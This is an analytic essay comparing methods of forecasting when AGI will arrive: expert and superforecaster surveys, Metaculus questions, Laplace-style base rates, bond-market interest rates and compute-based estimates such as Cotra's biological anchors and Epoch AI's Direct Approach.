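The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 and, if they do, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Multiplying the conditional chance by 80% gives an estimate of the overall chance by a given year.

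| Experts' forecast | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 assuming a linear rise between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047.

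These figures are approximate because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Here are three invented panellists.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Eva | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Finn | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' overall forecasts is 25%. With other numbers, that median could be higher than 40%. The Institute could calculate the actual median from the individual answers.

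### Questions that later opinion will settle

A panel votes to resolve the AGI question because there is no agreed test for AGI. Forecasters call this "intersubjective resolution". It lets the Institute score forecasts that it otherwise couldn't, but forecasters must then predict how the panel will vote as well as how AI will develop.

The Institute itself confused an expected share of panellists with a probability in its first LEAP report. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each one as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

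In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal shows how much the probability of an outcome can differ from the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the most common choice if rapid progress happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then (0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.2), or about 36%.

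The survey asked for a different quantity, the share of votes. Say she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 25% if it isn't. Her expected share is about 39%, which is her best answer if the Institute scores by squared error, as titotal reports. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 25%, the more likely of the two results. Few people would work this out at the end of a three-and-a-half-page question. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later said he had misread the question.

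The Institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as an expected share of panellists. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, replied that the mistake had no large effect on the main findings, which titotal accepts as fair. Karger also defended the format using the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is uninformative, but his forecast of how his peers will vote could still be useful. However, a single number can't separate a panellist's view of progress from their view of how the panel will vote. A panellist who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panel will vote at random. titotal recommends also asking for each person's own probability, even though nobody could score it.

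Voters may also disagree about what the descriptions mean. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) that even the "slow" scenario was close to AGI. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The 2026 AGI question is clearer because it asks for a probability rather than a share. But in its headline, the Institute described the result as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which leaves out the vote and the 20% chance that no majority agrees before 2100. The Institute planned monthly waves only through 2028, so the vote can take place only if someone keeps the panel going.

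### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus uses checklists instead of a vote. Its harder question has four tests, including one for robotics. In the Turing test, judges try to expose the machine, which makes it harder than a casual chat. The robotics test requires the kind of skill needed to assemble a model car from instructions. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must also be unified and able to explain its actions, so a developer couldn't bundle four specialised programs.

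The easier question dates from January 2020, when a user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted it. It also requires a single system to pass four tests:

- a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot competition
- 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret
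- a score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- exploring every room of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Even if a model far exceeded this standard in most respects, the question could stay open, because a single system has to pass all four tests and someone has to run them.

In 2020 the median for the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder reports that it later fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a single year. The table gives later medians for this question and the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Where a row gives two months, the first is for the easier question.

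| When Metaculus users gave the forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| July, August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The move to later dates in 2025 was part of a wider shift among forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes how timelines shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and then lengthened in the second half of 2025. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters, found the same reversal among several well-known forecasters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone in its comparison who updated their forecast between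 January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

Some of the delay would have occurred even if forecasters had not changed their views. In February 2025, the forecast for the harder question put the chance of AGI at 25% by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If the first 25% was spread evenly over time, about 10% fell in the eight months to the end of October 2025. Once those months had passed without AGI, the median would have moved to the date when the original forecast reached 55% (10% plus half of the remaining 90%), around late 2031. That shift is about half of the actual move from April 2030 to June 2033.

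The median date for the easier question, by contrast, kept moving later, staying about two years away from December 2024 to March 2026. By October 2026 it was less than a year away. The gap between the two medians also narrowed, from more than five and a half years in October 2025 to just over three years in October 2026, so users now seem to expect a shorter wait between the easier tests being passed and the harder ones, which include robotics. The October 2026 medians predate the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

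Metaculus and LEAP differ most about whether AGI might take a very long time. In August 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave a 1.4% chance of a date after 2199, whereas LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that no majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definitions do not explain this well, since Metaculus requires robotics and LEAP does not, which should make the Metaculus forecast later. LEAP's requirement of a majority vote may explain some of the difference. Metaculus users also appear to be unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours notes, and this may contribute too.

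### How far to trust a crowd

Part of the case for crowd forecasts is that averaging reduces independent errors. Suppose each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares, with variance s², and an independent personal part, with variance d². The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of s² + d²/n. With about 1,800 people, as on the harder Metaculus question, the personal part almost disappears, but the shared part remains in full. Forecasters who read the same benchmark results and commentary can all be wrong in the same direction, and adding more of them would not reduce that error.

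Superforecasters' general skill is a weak safeguard against this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did. The AGI questions also lack the quick feedback that makes tournaments work. The harder Metaculus question is due to close in 2199 and the easier one in 2200, so a careless forecaster may never receive a final score.

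AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes a stronger objection to forecasts of human extinction from AI, which it argues rest on no validated method. The essay does not object to forecasting in general, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, advises LEAP. But it also argues that a government acting on a probability should be able to explain where it came from, and this applies to AGI dates too. LEAP is more useful than Metaculus here because its panellists explain their forecasts. They wrote 1.7 million words of reasons in the first three waves, and readers can check those reasons against the evidence even when they can't check the date.

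AI systems can now make these forecasts too. One won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the form LEAP uses when it asks for the year of AGI.

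## Base rates and market interest rates

Surveys and forecasting panels depend on people's judgments about the state of AI research. Two other methods try to avoid relying on those judgments. The first uses base rates, meaning how long people have already tried to build AGI and how often comparable projects succeed. The second uses long-term interest rates, which should reflect what investors expect of the economy.

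### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed the daily chance is fixed but unknown, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

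In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) treats each year of AI research since 1956, the field's usual founding date, as a trial that failed to produce AGI. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

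Davidson thinks 20% is too high because the rule gives absurdly high probabilities at the start. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, rising to 99% if each trial is a month rather than a year.

### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year and keep the rest of the method. Call the first-year chance 1/(1 + b), which is equivalent to imagining one success and b failures before research began. The chance that the first n years all fail is b/(b + n). If they do, the chance that the next m years also fail is (b + n)/(b + n + m), so the chance of success in those m years is

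m/(b + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where b = 1. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, b is 299. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
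| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The long record of failure has little effect on the lower rows. Someone who started with an estimate of 1 in 300 would have lowered it only to 1 in 370 after 70 failures. A very low forecast therefore has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would probably take centuries.

Davidson bases the first-year chance on four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases. The most informative, in his view, is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and draws estimates from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50, with a lower bound of 1 in 3,000. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class has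 the best data but resembles AGI the least. He uses the fourth class, transformative technologies that researchers are now pursuing, to check that his reasoning doesn't predict too many successes. If there are ten and he expects fewer than 0.5 successes per decade, each should have a yearly chance below 1 in 100. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate.

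### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

Counting calendar years ignores how many people work on AI, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. But he estimates that AI research has grown at about 11% a year, so each year contains roughly two and a half times as many trials as it would at 4.3%. Both n and m in the formula grow by that factor, and the ten-year chance from 2026 becomes 25/(299 + 175 + 25), or about 5%, compared with 2.6% when counting years.

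His third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. To compare compute with researchers, he uses an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The compute forecast is higher because compute has grown so fast, and it depends heavily on future spending. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 11% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million and 20% if it costs $100 billion.

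| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall forecast, Davidson gives the three versions equal initial weight, reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then reduces the weight of whichever versions made the failures up to 2020 most surprising. He arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%), so his median is later than 2100. In a review from around 2022, staff at the research organisation Epoch AI rated this the best of the models that don't use the details of AI research, but they trusted a compute-based model more.

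### Start dates, reference classes and ignored evidence

The forecast depends on the starting year. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% counting from 1956 and 12% counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. One could object that people have tried to automate their work since civilisation began, and counting from 5000 BC lowers the chance to 0.2%. Davidson replies that a year in the ancient world shouldn't count as much as a modern one. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rises to between 4% and 5%.

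The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Davidson's list of successful technologies leaves out fields that failed, as he acknowledges, and few if any past inventions compare with AGI. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, called the method "useless" because AGI has no clear-cut first trial that could have a sensible probability. Davidson's answer is that the trials are only a device for producing a reasonable curve. He also simulated AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. That model gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about 50 years its results were within a factor of two of the original model's. This defends the formula well but doesn't support the first-year chance, which matters more.

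The method's most serious weakness is the evidence it leaves out. Davidson acknowledges this and presents his forecast as a starting point to update with other information. In 2021 he thought the omission made near-term forecasts too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. Now it probably makes them too low. The method counts the period that produced everything from ChatGPT to GPT-6 Astra as six more years of failure. When it measures trials in years, the annual chance of AGI has therefore fallen from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, even though AI has improved enormously. A base rate is still a useful check on the assumption that AGI must be either imminent or impossible, but a forecaster who relies on it alone ignores most of what is known.

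A commenter on Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed a different correction. If the number of people interested in AI timing keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of them will live shortly before it does, so anyone wondering when AGI will arrive should expect it sooner. The argument assumes that only AGI will end the growth in interest. People following any fashionable technology that never arrived would have reached a false conclusion by the same reasoning.

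### Why AGI might raise interest rates

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay, and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that real rates should rise if investors expect advanced AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers must offer higher rates.

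The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for their yearly risk of death, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If people are certain that growth will be 10%, the real rate is 11%.

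Investors' uncertainty makes the signal much fainter. Suppose a bond pays $1 in 30 years. If growth stays at 2%, that dollar is worth 41 cents today. If growth jumps to 10% after the first ten years, it is worth only 8 cents, because the people who receive it will be much richer. The bond's price is the average of the two values, weighted by the chance of each.

| Chance of fast growth from year 11 | Bond price | Implied real rate over 30 years |
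|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41 cents | 3.0% |
| 25% | 33 cents | 3.7% |
| 50% | 24 cents | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8 cents | 8.3% |

If investors saw a one in four chance of explosive economic growth, the 30-year interest rate would rise by only 0.7 percentage points. A one in four chance of extinction within 30 years would raise it by about one point. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide either increase.

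Chow and his co-authors concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. Low rates are hard to explain if investors confidently expect explosive growth within a decade, but much easier to explain if they give it a 25% chance.

### Why the market might not show it

Bond prices mainly reflect the views of the investors who trade the most money, and few of them may have thought seriously about AGI. A trader who expects AGI soon could in principle profit by selling long-term bonds short (borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later for less). But even a trader who is right could lose money. If the yield on the 30-year bond in the example first falls from 3% to 2%, its price rises by 35%, and the trader may have to close the position at a loss years before AGI arrives. The profit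 would also come when it is of little use, because AGI would have either made everyone rich or killed everyone. Buying shares in AI companies is a simpler way to act on the same belief, and it need not move bond yields. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, and they make the inefficient-market explanation more plausible here than it would be for an ordinary mispricing.

The formula may also be wrong for AGI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The growth may not reach the people whose saving sets the interest rate. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Because the gains go to owners of risky assets such as shares, households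 that rely on safe bonds expect to consume less, so they want to save more.

A year earlier, a different model by the same economist had given the opposite result. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's wealth when AI arrives will determine how much automated labour it controls. Competition for wealth then raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. Both models are coherent, so inferring a timeline from interest rates requires an assumption about who will own the AI.

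The prospect of an AI catastrophe could also move real interest rates in either direction. Saving is pointless if everyone will die, so fear of extinction should raise rates. But people would want safe savings in a disaster they survived, so if investors fear mass unemployment or a financial collapse more than extinction, worry about AI should lower real rates.

### Bond yields around model releases

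Interest rates have many causes, so a cleaner test is whether they move when news about AI arrives. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around the time of 15 AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, the annual returns from holding the bonds to maturity, fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. Before analysing the data, the two economists had expected unusually large moves in either direction, but the moves were of ordinary size and tended to be downward.

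A pattern that nobody predicted may be a coincidence, so new data matter. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) extends the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system" moved earlier or later around each one. To test for chance, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates, each with as many dates per year as the actual releases, and checked how often yields moved as much. The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A value below 0.05 is conventionally significant.

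| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 where the AGI date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 where the AGI date moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

Yields fell mainly when forecasters took a release as a sign of faster progress, the opposite of what the simple formula implies. The direction was the same in 2025, which the first study had not covered. It also stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, though the result was not always statistically significant. A stricter test, which allows for one company's release prompting another's, gave a p-value of 0.030 for the 17 releases over the shorter window but 0.120 over the longer one.

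The result still calls for caution. The fall begins 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders get early access, which might explain an early fall, but the only access period the paper reports is seven days, for GPT-4.5. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price also showed no clear pattern, which is odd if the releases carried important economic news.

Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would add up to 1.5 points, most of a normal growth rate. Faster-than-expected AI progress probably didn't make investors that pessimistic about growth.

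The fall in yields may have causes other than pessimism. The gains from AI may go to shareholders, as in Maresca's 2026 model, or to wealthy households that save much of their income and want safe assets. PIMCO, an asset manager, attributes about half of the fall in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?* to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for tying up money in long-term bonds. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours the explanation that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer. But the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, and corporate bond yields also fell, so safer government debt is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

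*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This may be because investors expect the gains from open models to spread more widely, which would bring the outcome closer to what the simple formula predicts. If so, bond yields are better evidence of who investors think will benefit from AI than of when they expect AGI.

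## Estimates from computing power

Forecasters who use computing power to predict when AGI will arrive estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI, project how much developers will be able to use each year, and find the first year when that is enough. Better algorithms get the same result from less calculation, so most forecasters project effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ in 2020 terms.

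Estimates from computing power compare how much computing power will be available with how much AGI requires. Researchers can project availability fairly reliably a few years ahead, because chips, prices and budgets are measurable and their trends have been steady enough. Nobody can measure the amount AGI requires until somebody has trained one.

### From running a brain to training one

Early estimates compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. On this basis, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). But a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and finding that program by training takes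 far more computation than running it.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model". She meant a model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, which is close to AGI.

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra looked for ways to estimate the compute that went into producing it. She called these "biological anchors", and Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* explains each one.

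The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, which is about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common middle estimate for the brain, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low and raised the median to 10²⁸, because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also imply that projects the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system, had a good chance of producing transformative AI.

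The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed an average of 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or a few thousand operations per second for each animal.

Three more anchors use the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model does about as much calculation per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. (A subjective second is however long the model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text.) Existing neural networks have a typical ratio of parameters to calculation, which gives the number of parameters. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, then give the number of data points.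 The training cost is

(FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (data points)

Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model must work before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. This is about a second for guessing the next word, but it could be months for a skill whose results take that long to appear, such as managing a research project. She considered this the largest uncertainty in the report and used short, medium and long ranges for it.

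The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes a long horizon, because evolution provides little feedback on any one genome.

| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
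| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | n/a | 10% |

The anchors' median estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion. With the uncertainty within each anchor included, the estimates range from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP, according to Epoch AI's review of timeline models. Cotra weighted the anchors by her own judgment, and nothing in the biology determines the weights.

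### The 2052 median

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra projected three trends.

- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of compute halves every two and a half years, levelling off after it has fallen about a millionfold.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

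Together these imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, before any of the limits apply. The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of estimates of the compute required that fall below the compute available that year. That probability is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

She thought the model gave too high a probability to the near future, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it gave too low a probability to the distant future, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up 2020 methods.

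Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what AI would need to do. AI that automates most of machine-learning research might be enough, because it would quickly help to build the rest. That research also seemed learnable through short-horizon training. Finally, she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

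### Deriving the requirement from scaling laws

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed in 2023, does without the brain. It starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained. A language model's loss, L, is its average surprise at each token of real text. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data, they found

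L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms measure how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and they shrink as the model and its training data grow.

An ideal judge deciding whether a person or the model wrote a passage would get, on average, evidence equal to those two terms from each token. The smaller the terms are, the longer the passage the judge needs. If the model's writing is indistinguishable from a scientist's over the length of a research paper, the model can presumably do the intellectual work that goes into writing one. The compute required for AGI is then the amount at which the judge would need a passage that long.

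With the published constants and the best split between N and D, those two terms add up to about 0.085 nats per token for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An ideal judge who wants odds of 19 to 1 needs ln 19, or 2.9, nats of evidence, which takes about 35 tokens. Human judges are much worse than ideal ones, so the last column shows the results if they need 50 times as much text, a factor chosen purely for illustration.

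| Training compute | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a human judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 35 | 1,700 |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 160 | 7,900 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 930 | 46,000 |

A paper of about 6,000 words would correspond to 10³¹ FLOP, and a short book to 10³⁶. Doubling the length takes about 90 times as much compute, so the estimate depends heavily on how long a task one thinks AGI must handle.

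Barnett and Besiroglu's approach is better read as a rough upper bound on the computing power needed than as a best guess. A model could do a scientist's job without being able to imitate one, and further training on top of text prediction may reach that point with less computing power. The true requirement could still be higher, because the approach extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the runs used to fit it, and averaging prediction error over all text could hide rare mistakes that ruin a long project.

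### How the requirement and the growth rate set the date

If the largest training run now uses C FLOP, AGI requires R, and effective compute multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

t = log(R/C) / log(g)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models grows by a factor of four to five a year, though data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025. Algorithms contribute about another factor of three a year, according to the Epoch AI figures in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* If C is 5 × 10²⁶, R is measured with today's algorithms, and g = 5 × 3 = 15, a requirement of 10³¹ is met in about 3.7 years and one of 10³⁶ in about 7.9.

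At the current pace of growth, each tenfold increase in the computing requirement adds about ten months, so a requirement 100,000 times larger adds only a little over four years. At the growth rate in Cotra's report, 2.5-fold a year, each tenfold increase would add two and a half years, so her wide spread of anchors affected the date much more than the same spread would now.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than the growth of compute. Researchers have to estimate how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new one, and the answer depends on the task. In this table, compute always grows fivefold a year, while the other assumptions vary.

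| Yearly gain from algorithms | Wait for 10³¹ FLOP | Wait for 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 5.3 years | 11.4 years |
| 1.7 times | 4.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |

At 15-fold annual growth, the wait rises from one year to twelve as the computing requirement goes from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, the range of Cotra's medians. The algorithm rate makes a smaller difference in either column, so the requirement is still the most important unknown while growth stays fast. The growth rate matters more when the requirement is higher, because any error in it compounds for longer.

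### Does the brain constrain AI design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. As a comparison, he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI from the date when computers could draw 20 watts. He expected new ideas to change the computing requirement completely before anyone reached it by scaling up 2020 methods, because if those methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have 30 years to find something better.

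Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms but defends the method as a way to set bounds. Training one enormous model by trial and error is an unusually brute-force route to AGI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date. A cleverer design would only make AGI arrive sooner. This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky, who also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, but it makes the method much less informative. People can use a loose upper bound to judge that AGI this century is plausible, but not to decide whether to expect it in 2030 or 2060.

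The evolution anchor is meant to be a safe, generous upper bound, but it counts only the computation inside nervous systems. A developer who copied evolution would also have to simulate an environment for the animals to live in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that this could take far more computing power than storing text or running an Atari game, as Cotra herself recognised. If so, the anchor is too low to be a true maximum, at least for anyone who thinks AGI might need something like evolution.

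So far, AI progress has fit Cotra's premise better than Yudkowsky's alternative. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI has improved since 2020 mainly through more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, with no change as radical as the one Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The main candidate for such a change is the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. But Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded early or something replaced it. Early success now looks more likely, and it would make him right about the date even without a replacement for deep learning.

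### Checking the growth rates

Cotra's projections for spending and chip prices were close to what happened, but her estimate of algorithmic progress, about 30% a year, was much too low. Epoch AI later measured it at about 200% a year, a tripling.

Her main evidence was the image-recognition analysis that Davidson also used, which implies a halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can target a narrow test directly but can't do the same for a transformative task. The adjustment was sensible but went in the wrong direction, as progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than on the image test, which was old and easy and had few improvements left to find.

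Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that an elaborate model could depend on a couple of rough guesses. He was mainly criticising a different assumption, that the price of compute would keep falling, but his general point was right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price and algorithm trends where it should have used ranges.

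A later model by Davidson uses the same method and adds the effect of AI speeding up research. John Crox updated it with newer figures from Epoch AI, which moved the median from 2043 to 2030. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with the roughly 2.5-fold that Davidson's model had expected. Astral Codex Ten gives 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold for the same comparison. Both sources show growth well above what the models assumed.

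The measurements test only the growth rates, not whether 10³², 10³⁷ or some other number is enough. The new date is therefore not a vindication, even though 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect.

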